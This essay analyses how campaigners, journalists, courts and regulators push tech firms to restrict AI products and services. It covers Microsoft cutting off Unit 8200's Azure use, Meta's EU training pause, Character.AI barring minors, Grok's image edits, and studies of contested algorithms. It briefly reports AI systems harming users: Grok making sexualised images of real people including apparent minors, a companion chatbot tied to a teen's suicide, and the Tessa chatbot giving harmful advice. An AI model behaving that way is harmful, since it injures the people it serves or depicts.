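Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, has no customers or share price, so campaigners have almost no leverage over it. But it used Microsoft's Azure cloud service. No Azure for Apartheid, a group led by Microsoft workers, demanded that the company end all its ties with the Israeli military.

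After press reports about the military's use of its technology, Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to do another. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence of misuse. It also admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, as a shareholder proposal published by the faith-based group IPJC (2026) points out.

On 6 August the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, published a much more specific allegation, that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls Palestinians made in Gaza and the West Bank. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a later Guardian story carried by the Irish Examiner, reports that the archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre and that people in the unit summed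 up its aim as "a million calls an hour".

Microsoft announced a new review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" certain cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft based the decision on its standard terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

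Four groups can claim some credit for this restriction, and the journalists have the best claim. The Guardian itself reported that the decision resulted directly from its investigation, but Smith also thanked the newspaper and explained that its sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. The restriction also closely matches the allegation, since Microsoft acted against the unit and the kind of use that the Guardian had described and left the rest of its business with the Israeli military alone.

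Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) reports that employees had been raising the same risks since 2024 without getting Microsoft to cut anything off. That suggests their pressure wasn't enough by itself, though it probably affected how seriously Microsoft took the new allegation. Smith announced the decision in an email to staff and acknowledged that many of them cared about the subject. The company later gave employees a way to report concerns anonymously about how customers use its technology. It had also fired four workers who took part in the protests.

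Outside campaigners are hard to separate from employees here because they protested together. In August, workers, former workers and local activists set up camp at Microsoft's headquarters, paddled kayaks past executives' waterfront homes and staged a sit-in at Smith's office. Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft engineer and one of the organisers, called the September decision "validation that direct action works", according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). The camp can't explain Microsoft's review, which was announced a few days earlier, but it may have added pressure on the company to act on any evidence it found.

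Human rights organisations, including Access Now, had also written to Microsoft privately. They published the letter in October, along with a call for the company to do more (Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025)).

Investors probably had the least influence on the September decision. On 1 July, before the Guardian's story, 59 shareholders filed a proposal that asked only for a report on how Microsoft checks for human rights abuses by its customers (*Risky Business* (2025)). They held a little over $80 million in shares, a tiny part of a company worth trillions. The vote came in December, more than two months after the cut, and 26.34 percent supported the proposal, according to Microsoft.

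That is a high vote for a first attempt. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, had backed the proposal. GeekWire also reports a campaign against it. JLens, an investment adviser linked to the Anti-Defamation League, said the proposal was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel. Like Apple with its photo scan, Microsoft had other critics who were ready to object if it gave way.

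Most likely, the Guardian's evidence caused the restriction, and the staff and campaigners made it risky for Microsoft to ignore that evidence. The campaign against Microsoft was much the same in May as in August, except that in August it also had an allegation of conduct that Microsoft's own rules prohibited. Legal risk may have contributed too, because the recordings were in the Netherlands, where European data protection law applies. However, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties didn't file its complaint with a regulator until December, after Microsoft had acted.

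The restriction probably did little to stop the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's story, about seven weeks before Microsoft cut the unit off. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft wouldn't tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the work to the military's other Microsoft subscriptions (The New Arab).

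Microsoft completed its inquiry in June 2026 (Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry into Israel’s use* (2026)). In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises periodic reviews of how it applies its policies and closer checks before it signs national security contracts. It also confirms that it still supplies Israel's defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

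The investors complain that these steps have no deadlines and that Microsoft hasn't said whether the military used the recordings to choose targets in Gaza. They count at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military. Their proposal goes to another vote on 8 December 2026, and its backers now hold more than $300 million in shares.

### Borrowing someone else's leverage

The studios, OpenAI and Microsoft could all impose a loss without first persuading the public to act. The studios could sue, OpenAI could cut off a toy maker's access to its models, and Microsoft could cut off a customer's storage. Each could also cite a rule and so present its decision as enforcement rather than taking sides.

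Copyright is the most independent of these sources of pressure because OpenAI can't rewrite it. Terms of service are weaker because the supplier writes them, decides when a customer has broken them, and can excuse the violation a week later. A contract can also prevent the supplier from enforcing them, as Google's Project Nimbus agreement does.

PIRG and the Guardian had no power of their own to force a change. They succeeded by finding evidence that a customer was breaking a rule its supplier had already published. This approach takes few resources and few supporters, but the supplier will usually go no further than its rule requires. The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid wanted Microsoft to stop working with the Israeli military, but Microsoft's terms don't forbid selling to an army.

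Groups with no leverage and no evidence of a broken rule would probably have won much less. Sora allows a rough comparison because different people objected to it in the same month. Altman answered the owners of famous characters in three days. Cranston, backed by a union and the biggest talent agencies, had a joint statement in under three weeks. The people harmed by the videos still had no redress when the app closed. But Hollywood also has money, lawyers and easy access to reporters, so it would have been heard sooner than most people even without copyright.

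Even strong pressure through a supplier has less effect when the target can switch to another. Kumma's owners could already choose between AI models on a website, and Unit 8200 apparently needed only days to move its archive. Cloud storage closely resembles the interchangeable product in Abito, Besanko and Diermeier's model, which suggests that campaigners should now press the supplier least inclined to regulate itself.

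Some campaigners have turned to Amazon, whose cloud division says it can't see what its customers run. Microsoft's investigators found their evidence about the Israeli military without looking at its files. They used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and records of how much storage the military was using. Amazon presumably keeps similar records.

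## Concessions made under the threat of law

Amazon's only stated reason for stopping police use of Rekognition was that Congress might need time to write rules. *Self-regulation*, meaning limits a firm sets for itself, can end a campaign and can also persuade a government not to regulate the firm. If it persuades the government, campaigners who celebrate the concession may have helped the company avoid a stricter law.

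### Three players, each waiting for another

In *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad study who gains from self-regulation by modeling a firm, an activist and a regulator. Any of the three can act at any moment, whereas Baron and Diermeier's activist makes one offer, which the firm accepts or rejects. The firm can limit itself, the activist can start or end a boycott, and the regulator can impose a rule. Each move is costly, so each player would prefer someone else to act.

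When no regulator is likely to step in, a boycott is a *war of attrition*, in which both sides lose money while it lasts and each hopes the other will give up. The activist keeps going because the firm is more likely to change during a boycott than after one.

Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage platform, is a similar case. Egorov and Harstad's *Boycotts are more likely to be effective* (2018) notes that governments supported the plan, so Greenpeace could succeed only by appealing to consumers. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 percent, and the company abandoned the plan after two months of protests.

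In this situation, being able to give in is bad for the firm. If Shell could have made itself unable to back down, Greenpeace would have had no reason to start a boycott. Private politics therefore helps activists and harms firms when there is no active regulator.

With an active regulator, both effects reverse. The firm limits itself to avoid a rule that would cost it more, and the regulator holds back in the hope that the firm will act. The firm benefits from the delay and the cheaper limit, but the delay hurts the activist, who wanted the change as soon as possible.

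| | If the firm can limit itself | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| **No active regulator** | Activists have a chance of winning a change | Activists have no reason to boycott, and nothing changes |
| **Active regulator** | The change comes after a delay, from the firm or the regulator | The regulator imposes a rule at once |

### A worked example of the delay

An earlier working paper with the same title, by Egorov and Harstad (2013), gives formulas for how quickly each side acts. Suppose no boycott is running, so only the firm and the regulator can change anything. Limiting itself would cost the firm 10 million dollars a year, while a clumsier government rule would cost it 15 million. The regulator values the change at 30 million a year but would spend 10 million a year administering a rule. Everyone discounts the future at 10 percent a year.

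If the regulator were certain to act soon, the firm would limit itself immediately and save 5 million a year. But a regulator who expected that would wait, to avoid the cost of administering a rule. And if the firm knew that the regulator would only wait, it would do nothing. So neither side can be certain to move or certain to wait. Each moves at random, at a rate that leaves the other with no reason to prefer acting to waiting:

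- firm's rate = *r*(*B* − *A*) / *A* = 0.1 × (30 − 10) / 10 = 0.2 a year
- regulator's rate = *rC* / *X* = 0.1 × 10 / 5 = 0.2 a year

Here *r* is the discount rate, *B* the regulator's benefit, *A* its administrative cost, *C* the firm's cost of limiting itself, and *X* the extra cost to the firm of a government rule. The two rates add up to 0.4 a year, so the change takes two and a half years on average, and the firm and the regulator are equally likely to make it.

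If the firm cannot limit itself, the regulator has no reason to wait and acts on the first day. The firm then pays 15 million a year, compared with the equivalent of 10 million if it could limit itself. The activist gets the whole benefit immediately, whereas waiting would have reduced its value by a fifth.

An active regulator also changes why activists boycott. In the working paper, they boycott because the regulator is more likely to act while the boycott lasts. The boycott doesn't make the firm any more likely to limit itself.

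### How far to trust the model

The reversal appears in both the working paper and the published article, but some predictions about boycotts are less consistent. In the working paper, a boycott that costs the firm more is more likely to fail, because the firm will hold out against an expensive boycott only if it expects the activist to give up soon. The 2018 summary says instead that boycotts succeed more often in competitive industries, where they cost activists little and firms a lot. This second prediction is easier to reconcile with the cost theories and common sense.

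Several assumptions produce the reversal:

- A government rule costs the firm more than limiting itself does.
- The regulator would rather the firm acted, but is willing to impose a rule if it has to.
- Activists value a voluntary limit as much as a government rule.
- Self-regulation is permanent.

The last two are doubtful for AI. A company can drop a voluntary limit when attention moves elsewhere, and it usually offers less than its critics asked for. In the working paper's own example, activists boycotted Nestlé for its marketing of infant formula. The company sometimes made minor concessions and later went back on them, and governments eventually intervened.

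Some experimental evidence suggests that voluntary limits reduce demand for regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes that firms had joined. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. A single AI company that restricts its own product would therefore probably do little to prevent a law aimed at the whole industry.

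Egorov and Harstad say their model is consistent with the United States having more activism and self-regulation and Europe having more public regulation. The comparison is very broad, and the two differ in many other ways. Individual disputes can show more about who moved first and why.

### Meta's training pause in Europe

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its language model on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. Meta then notified users that the change would take effect on 26 June. They could object by filling in a form, but Meta would not ask for their consent.

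The Vienna-based privacy group noyb wanted Meta to ask permission first. On 6 June 2024, it filed complaints with data protection authorities in 11 countries and requested an urgency procedure, which under EU law lets a national authority order a temporary halt and can lead to a decision for the whole bloc (noyb, 2024). By noyb's count, its earlier actions against Meta had led to more than €1.5 billion in fines, so the company had reason to take the complaints seriously.

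Meta met the Irish regulator on 13 June and postponed the training, according to the Hamburg data protection commissioner's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024). Meta also postponed the European launch of its AI applications. The announcement came on 14 June, eight days after noyb's complaints.

Meta, the Irish regulator and noyb described the pause differently. According to The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024), Meta said it was "disappointed by the request" from the regulator, which had acted on behalf of authorities across Europe. In *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), the regulator welcomed "the decision by Meta" and said the decision followed intensive engagement. In a statement that day, noyb (2024) called the pause a preliminary win and said the regulator had first approved the plan, then made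 a "U-turn" under pressure from the complaints and other authorities.

The Irish regulator's request was the immediate cause, since Meta plainly did not want to stop. But the regulator had known about the plan for almost three months, and Meta was still telling users in early June that it would go ahead. By filing in 11 countries, noyb added pressure on the regulator from outside Ireland, giving other authorities a formal reason to get involved and a deadline for doing so.

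But noyb may only have sped up a decision that was coming anyway. Norway's regulator had publicly called the plan's legality doubtful two days before the complaints. The Irish commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) says the commission found problems when it reviewed Meta's plans and told the company about them. It does not mention noyb. Two months after the pause, the commission took the social network X to court over its AI training, before noyb had complained about X (Fortune, 2024). This shows that the commission could act without noyb, although what happened in June may have made it bolder.

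Meta's return to the plan in 2025 is a better test, because noyb was making much the same demand but the regulator no longer objected. At the commission's request, the EU's board of data protection authorities had issued an opinion in December 2024 that set out general criteria for AI training. Meta revised its plan, giving users longer notice and an easier objection form and adding filters and other measures to protect personal data. It announced that training would begin on 27 May. The regulator required a report on how well the safeguards worked.

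This time the campaigners failed to stop Meta, which began training on the planned date, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). In May noyb had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and warned that a European class action could bring damages in the billions. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne for an emergency ban, but the court refused on 23 May after a preliminary review found no breach of EU privacy law or the EU's Digital Markets Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision*. German regulators had also started an urgency procedure, as noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) reports.

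The campaigners therefore won an 11-month delay and a better way to opt out, but Meta never agreed to ask for consent. This looks like Egorov and Harstad's case with an active regulator, in which the firm improves its conduct just enough for the regulator to hold back. Their model also predicts that the option of self-regulation harms campaigners, but it is less clear that it harmed noyb. It did so only if the regulator would otherwise have banned the training, and the Cologne ruling suggests that such a ban might not have survived in court.

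The delay still had some value because training is hard to undo. Anyone who objected before 27 May 2025 kept their posts out of the first round of training, while users who learned about the plan afterwards could only limit what Meta used in later rounds.

### Character.AI and teenagers

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including fictional heroes, celebrities and romantic partners. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. Character.AI added safety notices, a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents. These redesigns let it keep its young users.

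The pressure increased sharply in 2025. In April Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews media for families, advised that nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots. In May the judge in Garcia's case allowed most of it to proceed, which made a trial possible. In September ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, which had campaigned against Apple, published a test in which adults using accounts registered to children recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation. That month the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven chatbot companies, including Character.AI, and Garcia told a Senate hearing about her son.

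On 29 October Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day. It would also introduce age checks. Teenagers could still use the app to make videos and stories, but this was a large restriction because open-ended conversation was the main reason to use the product.

Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators, but no law in force required the ban. Two weeks earlier, California had passed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to remind minors that they were talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who mentioned suicide. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept many companion chatbots away from children. A bill to ban AI companions for minors nationwide reached the US Senate on 28 October, one day before the announcement. The bill was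 probably not the cause, because a company can't plan a change like this overnight, but anyone who had watched the September hearing could have expected such a bill.

Families and campaign groups supplied most of the evidence that politicians then used. The Federal Trade Commission had asked for information but had not accused anyone of breaking the law. Garcia's lawsuit made her son's conversations public, and testers showed that similar conversations continued after the company added safeguards. Regulators acting alone would probably have started later and asked for less, as California did.

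The lawsuits also created a threat that did not depend on a new law. If a jury found the product defective, each additional teenage user could add to the damages. Character.AI said minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so excluding them would cost it fairly little and could spare it enormous damages. In Luders's terms, it was an accommodator. OpenAI also faced a lawsuit over a teenager's death that autumn, but it added parental controls and kept teenagers on ChatGPT, which many of them used for schoolwork.

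Legislation and litigation both became more threatening in the same weeks, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The litigation had begun earlier, and in January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, as did Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. Excluding minors could reduce future claims but did nothing about existing ones. Garcia's lawsuit probably first changed the company's private estimate of how much its young users might cost it.

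### Grok's image editing

Around the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures were of children. Grok replied in public, so the person in the photograph could find the result under her own post. The Paris research group AI Forensics examined about 20,000 of Grok's images from the holiday week. About half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

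xAI retreated in two steps. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, while people could still make images free of charge in the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office called this insulting to victims, since it turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X said that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It would also block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal.

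Governments did much more between those two dates than in the disputes over Meta and Character.AI. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation and could fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced an investigation on the day of the second retreat. By then the company was reacting to enforcement as well as the threat of it, so the January limits were only partly self-regulation.

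The wording of the second announcement is further evidence that law mattered, because it made a safeguard depend on the user's location. Limiting a safeguard in this way can help a company avoid prosecution but does little to protect its reputation, since an offensive picture made in one country is visible in all the others. However, the ban on editing real people's photographs applied everywhere, and it was this editing that had caused the public outcry.

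Victims and researchers made the enforcement possible. No regulator was counting Grok's images over the holidays, and many of the women affected learned what had happened from other users. Victims published examples and spoke to reporters, and AI Forensics showed that these examples were part of a wider pattern. Governments could probably have gathered the same evidence, but it would have taken them much longer than two weeks.

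Campaigners had less success when they pressed X's distributors. On 14 January a coalition of 28 women's, child-safety and digital rights groups asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Both companies have rules against sexual content made without consent, so the coalition could appeal to those rules, an approach that had worked for PIRG and the Guardian. Neither company removed the apps. Removing X would have been a far bigger step for Apple than dropping a teddy bear was for OpenAI, and it would have meant a conflict with Musk.

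The limits did not prevent further action, which fits the finding by Malhotra and colleagues that voluntary measures work only when almost a whole industry joins. Ofcom kept its investigation open, and the European Commission began a formal one on 26 January. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access only after the company gave them assurances. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still produce sexualised pictures of people even when told that those people did not consent. A regulator that had closed its case on 14 January would have relied on a promise that the company was not fully keeping.

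### Lobbying to weaken the threat

Companies can also lobby to remove the threat of law, which would give them less reason to limit themselves. In their working paper, Egorov and Harstad leave lobbying to future research, but their formulas can be used to illustrate its possible effect. Suppose lobbying makes a rule politically harder to impose, raising the regulator's cost in the worked example from 10 million to 20 million a year. The firm's rate of self-regulation then falls from 0.2 to 0.05 a year, and the average wait for any kind of limit rises from two and a half years to four.

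In the model, the firm gains nothing from this, because the regulator still moves at the same rate and the firm's expected cost stays the same. The firm benefits only if lobbying pushes the regulator's cost above 30 million, the value of the change, since the regulator then has no reason to act. Real companies may also gain from softer rules, which the example leaves out.

A fight over US policy in May 2026 shows how quickly lobbying can work. President Trump was about to sign an executive order that would have let AI companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Officials had drafted the order after Anthropic announced Mythos and restricted access to it. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support.

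On 21 May, with executives already travelling to Washington for the ceremony, Trump postponed the order indefinitely. David Sacks, his AI adviser until March, Musk, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had all phoned him that day to object. Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies had both recently retreated from AI plans under government pressure. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence, slow releases, and be easy for a later president to make compulsory. Trump said he did not want anything to get in the way of the US lead over China.

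Supporters of testing had public opinion on their side. Earlier that week more than 60 of Trump's political allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed an open letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government testing and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute has an interest in such results, but a much smaller majority would still have disagreed with Sacks. A few phone calls from people with access to the president outweighed this support for testing, at least for that week.

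The model treats the industry as a single firm, which is a weakness here. Anthropic had already put itself at a disadvantage by limiting Mythos, and a testing system that also applied to its rivals might have reduced that disadvantage. Egorov and Harstad describe an argument by the economists Lyon and Salant that activists sometimes press individual firms because a firm that has accepted a limit would prefer its competitors to accept it too, and may then support a law that it would once have opposed. Anthropic's support for the order is consistent with this, but the company had favoured safety testing long before Mythos, and OpenAI supported the order as well.

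Activists may be especially useful when companies have this much influence over the government. In *Activists versus Captured Regulators*, Daubanes and Rochet (2013) model a captured regulator, one that serves the industry's interests. The activists in the model know less than the regulator and their protests are wasteful, but they can still make society better off because they discipline the regulator and money doesn't influence them. Schrems described the Irish commission in similar terms in 2024, when he accused it of making illegal deals with big technology companies. He is a campaigner describing an opponent, but the commission did change its position after other authorities became involved.

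The executives' calls delayed government action only briefly before Trump signed an order. The government was also restricting individual models without any general system of review. According to Kahn, the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, while OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5, a model of almost the same ability, without similar scrutiny. In June the government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Defeating a voluntary testing scheme would not have removed the threat of government action for a company in that position, and might have made such action harder to predict.

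## What studies of many contested AI systems found, and how long wins lasted

A single dispute, such as the one over Recall, can show why one company changed course but not whether others would. Johnson and colleagues looked for patterns across 40 contested systems, and Pi and colleagues did so across 43 disputes. Many of the owners were welfare offices, police forces, hospitals and schools rather than technology companies. In both studies, critics tended to win in similar circumstances. Owners also often reversed their concessions or carried them out only in part.

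### From discovery to shutdown

Johnson and colleagues built a month-by-month timeline for each system from news reports, research papers, court documents and social media posts. They sorted the events into six phases:

1. *Discovery:* the public learns that a system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh had been trying out a system for predicting crime for more than a year before a public report revealed it.
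2. *Diagnosis:* critics gather evidence, by testing the system or by requesting records about it. In Missouri, legal aid groups, researchers and nurses filled out assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a planned algorithm would change their home care.
3. *Dissemination:* critics spread what they have found, usually online or through the press.
4. *Dialogue:* the owner answers the critics, or refuses to.
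5. *Decision:* the owner keeps the system, repairs it or abandons it, unless a court or a new law decides first.
6. *Death:* the owner shuts down an abandoned system and deals with what it has left behind.

A dispute can skip phases or return to an earlier one, and Johnson and colleagues warn campaigners not to treat the list as instructions.

The speed at which organizations responded to objections varied widely. In May 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot called Tessa. A user posted that Tessa had given her harmful advice, and the association's head of communications accused her of lying. After other users objected, the official withdrew the accusation, and the association shut Tessa down in June. In Jordan, an algorithm that ranks poor households for cash assistance was still in use in 2024, five years after its launch. Officials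 won't reveal which indicators of poverty it uses.

System owners who replied in private were less likely to fix the problem. For example, users of the video-call service Zoom noticed that its virtual backgrounds worked worse for people with darker skin. Zoom didn't respond until one complaint went viral, and then it invited the person who had posted it to a call. That person was reassured, but nobody else learned what Zoom had promised.

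Abandoning a system rarely helped the people it had already harmed. As far as the researchers could tell, employers who dropped a hiring algorithm did not reconsider the applicants it had rejected. The Dutch government, however, paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had led it to falsely accuse of benefits fraud.

### What made owners decide sooner

Johnson and colleagues also compared systems that owners abandoned within days with those that lasted for months or years. They identified seven factors:

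| Factor | Sooner | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the system | Consumers use it themselves | An organisation uses it on people who may not know |
| Stated purpose | Critics can identify the purpose and argue against it | The purpose is hidden or vague |
| Dependence | It stands alone, like a chatbot | Other procedures rely on it |
| Public notice | The owner announces it before use | The owner says nothing for months or years |
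| Access | Outsiders can test it | Only the owner's staff can run it |
| Visibility of criticism | The press covers it or it goes viral | Few people hear of it |
| Law | Lawmakers pass an explicit ban | Critics have to rely on older laws in court |

Consumers who dislike a chatbot can stop using it and publish its answers, while someone the police identify with face recognition may never find out that a computer was involved. Tessa's users and Jordan's poor households differed in the same way.

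Conceding is harder for organizations that depend on the contested system. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people received. When courts ruled against it, officials had to hurry to design a new process and train people to make the assessments again. Johnson and colleagues advise system owners to plan and budget for a replacement from the start, which would also make it easier to concede.

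Court cases and government enforcement took much longer than voluntary decisions. In Idaho, lawyers for people who had lost care spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement. People mostly sue owners who have already refused to change, and those owners would probably have taken years to change course anyway, so the longer times don't show that suing slows a dispute down.

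The seven factors also overlap. A consumer chatbot is usually a standalone product, and outsiders can test it and post the results, so it has four advantages at once. Forty cases are too few to separate the factors' effects. Johnson and colleagues call some differences "significant" but don't report a statistical test, so their results are best read as informed observations.

The effect of press coverage is also hard to isolate. Oregon's human services department decided to drop a tool for screening child-welfare calls two weeks after an Associated Press story about racial bias in a similar tool. One of the state's US senators had contacted the department as soon as the story appeared. The department may have been reacting to the story, the senator or both.

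### Four quick endings and several stalled disputes

Pi and colleagues identified five factors: whether critics can trace a visible harm to someone's decision, whether they form a coalition and get noticed, what the owner would lose by giving in (including whether it has an alternative to the system), whether anyone can enforce a change, and how critics define the problem.

Four disputes ended especially fast:

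- In August 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40 percent of the A-level grades that British schools had expected for their students. After protests and legal threats, the government went back to teachers' grades within days.
- In December 2020 Stanford's hospital used an algorithm that left frontline staff out of its first round of Covid vaccinations. Staff protested, and within days the hospital let people decide the order instead.
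- The South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended its chatbot Lee-Luda in January 2021, soon after its launch, because it produced hate speech and the company had trained it on private messages without consent.
- The eating disorders association shut down Tessa within weeks.

In each case, the harm was immediate and people could see who was responsible. The systems were also easy to withdraw, because teachers had already assessed their students, a hospital can draw up a list by hand, and nothing else depended on the two chatbots.

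Having a cheap alternative probably mattered most. In Arkansas the harm was just as clear, since nearly half of the people in the programme lost a large share of their care hours and everyone knew which agency was responsible. Legal aid groups and the press took up the issue, but the state still took about three years to drop the algorithm, and the dispute lasted seven. The state could have returned to human assessors, but that would have been expensive and slow.

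This fits the cost theories better than a list of five separate factors does. A visible harm, a coalition and a court all raise the cost of refusing, while an alternative lowers the cost of conceding. But Pi and colleagues found that strength in one factor could not make up for weakness in another. If so, a campaign with excellent publicity but no affordable alternative would fail, whereas a simple comparison of costs implies that it could eventually win with enough publicity.

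In the disputes that stalled, the owners badly wanted to keep what critics opposed. Consumer groups challenged face recognition in São Paulo's metro. A judge suspended it in 2022, but another court overturned the suspension that October. The authorities argued that they had already invested in the system and would lose more by abandoning it. The campaign against Project Nimbus and a 2023 open letter asking AI developers to pause training also failed. According to Pi and colleagues, critics in all three disputes objected mainly to harm they expected in the future.

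The obstacles can change during a dispute, as they did in Idaho. People with disabilities sued in 2012 after the state cut their care budgets using a formula that it said was a trade secret. Their lawyers switched from arguing about the formula to arguing that the state had given people no fair chance to challenge the cuts. That argument worked, and in 2017 the state agreed to replace the formula. Enforcing the agreement then became the hard part. In March 2025 a court held the state department in contempt and appointed an official to supervise it, but in 2026 the state still had not finished carrying out the agreement.

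### Why neither study gives a success rate

Neither team drew a random sample. Johnson and colleagues started with cases they knew, then searched three databases of AI incidents, asked experts and looked for examples outside the United States and Europe. They stopped adding cases when further ones suggested no new themes.

Pi and colleagues searched one of the same databases for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", which returned 296 results. They added cases from news reports and earlier research, including Johnson and colleagues' study, and ended up with 87 candidates. They kept the 43 in which someone had made a specific demand to an identifiable organisation. The two studies cover some of the same disputes, and at least 14 of the 43 case descriptions cite Johnson and colleagues, so the studies do not independently confirm each other.

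Counting only well-documented disputes can greatly exaggerate how often critics win. Suppose critics contest 1,000 systems and get 100 of them withdrawn, a success rate of 10 percent. If reporters cover half of the wins but only 5 percent of the losses, researchers will find 50 wins and 45 losses, and critics will appear to win 53 percent of the time. Nobody knows the real proportions, and the count could instead understate critics' success if owners often fix systems quietly after private complaints.

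The number of wins also depends on how a win is defined. Johnson and colleagues counted a system as abandoned if even one user, such as a police force, had dropped it, so their 24 abandoned systems include some that were still in use elsewhere.

The durations are also misleading. Pi and colleagues recorded 13 disputes as ending in the year they began, but in three of them the campaigners got nothing. The 27 finished disputes had lasted 1.4 years on average, while the 16 still running had already lasted 4.75 years. Counting only finished disputes therefore makes these conflicts look much shorter than they are.

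The studies can show that an outcome is possible and suggest why. For example, a government can reverse a national decision within days, and a legal victory can remain unfinished for nine years.

### How critics' arguments change managers' minds

An experiment can isolate the effect of what critics say, which case studies cannot do because a campaign also brings publicity and sometimes lawsuits. In January 2020, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz asked about 500 Americans with management experience whether a company should adopt an algorithm (*The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, 2020). Each person considered one case about hiring and one about bank loans. In both, the algorithm treated groups unequally, but less so than the human process it would replace. Some participants saw that comparison, some could click to see it, and others were not told about it.

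Between the two cases, a third of the managers read an article arguing that no one can remove all bias from AI, another third read one arguing that a biased algorithm can still be fairer than people, and the rest read nothing.

The first article lowered managers' willingness to recommend the algorithm by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average manager to about the 39th percentile. It also raised how likely they thought lawsuits and bad publicity were by 0.19 standard deviations. The second article raised willingness to recommend the algorithm by 0.19 standard deviations and made lawsuits and bad publicity seem less likely. The first article still reduced support when the researchers told managers to assume six months of engineering work on the problem.

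A second experiment, also with about 500 people, tested how much presentation matters. Managers read an expert's report for or against the algorithm, either in a plain version from a sociologist or in a version from a physicist that repeated its points in mathematical notation. The physicist's version added no new argument, but it lowered recommendations by a further 0.21 standard deviations when the report was critical and raised them by a further 0.27 when it was favourable.

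These results support the idea that critics influence firms partly by changing what managers expect a decision to cost. But they are weak evidence of how real companies behave. The managers had no money at stake and answered right after reading, and only about half said they made or might make such decisions at work. In a company, they would also hear someone argue the other side.

The experiment also shows how a successful campaign can do harm. Managers who turned against the algorithm were choosing a more unequal human process. Cowgill and colleagues point out that human decisions are harder to audit, so a company might reduce its risk of being sued without treating anyone more fairly. Campaigners who want a system withdrawn therefore need to know what would replace it.

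### Withdrawn here, sold there

Many concessions are short-lived. Microsoft released Recall ten months after postponing it, Meta resumed its plan to train on Europeans' posts after eleven months, and FoloToy put its bear back on sale in about a week.

Whether a concession has lasted depends on what the critics asked for, so the return of a withdrawn system isn't always a defeat for them. Scatter Lab released a new version of its chatbot Lee-Luda in 2022 and published a checklist on AI ethics. People had objected to the chatbot's hate speech and its use of private messages, not to chatbots in general, so a version without those faults would have met their demand.

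Other systems stay in use elsewhere after some customers drop them. PredPol sold US police forces software that predicted where crimes would happen. Critics said it directed officers to neighbourhoods they already policed heavily, and some cities, including Palo Alto and Los Angeles, stopped using it. Public records later showed that PredPol still had contracts with dozens of other cities, many of which had never disclosed them.

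PredPol, which had called itself "The Predictive Policing Company", then renamed itself Geolitica and adopted the slogan "Data-Driven Community Policing". SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023 and still maintained versions of the prediction software as of 2024. When a city stopped using the software, its makers lost only that one customer.

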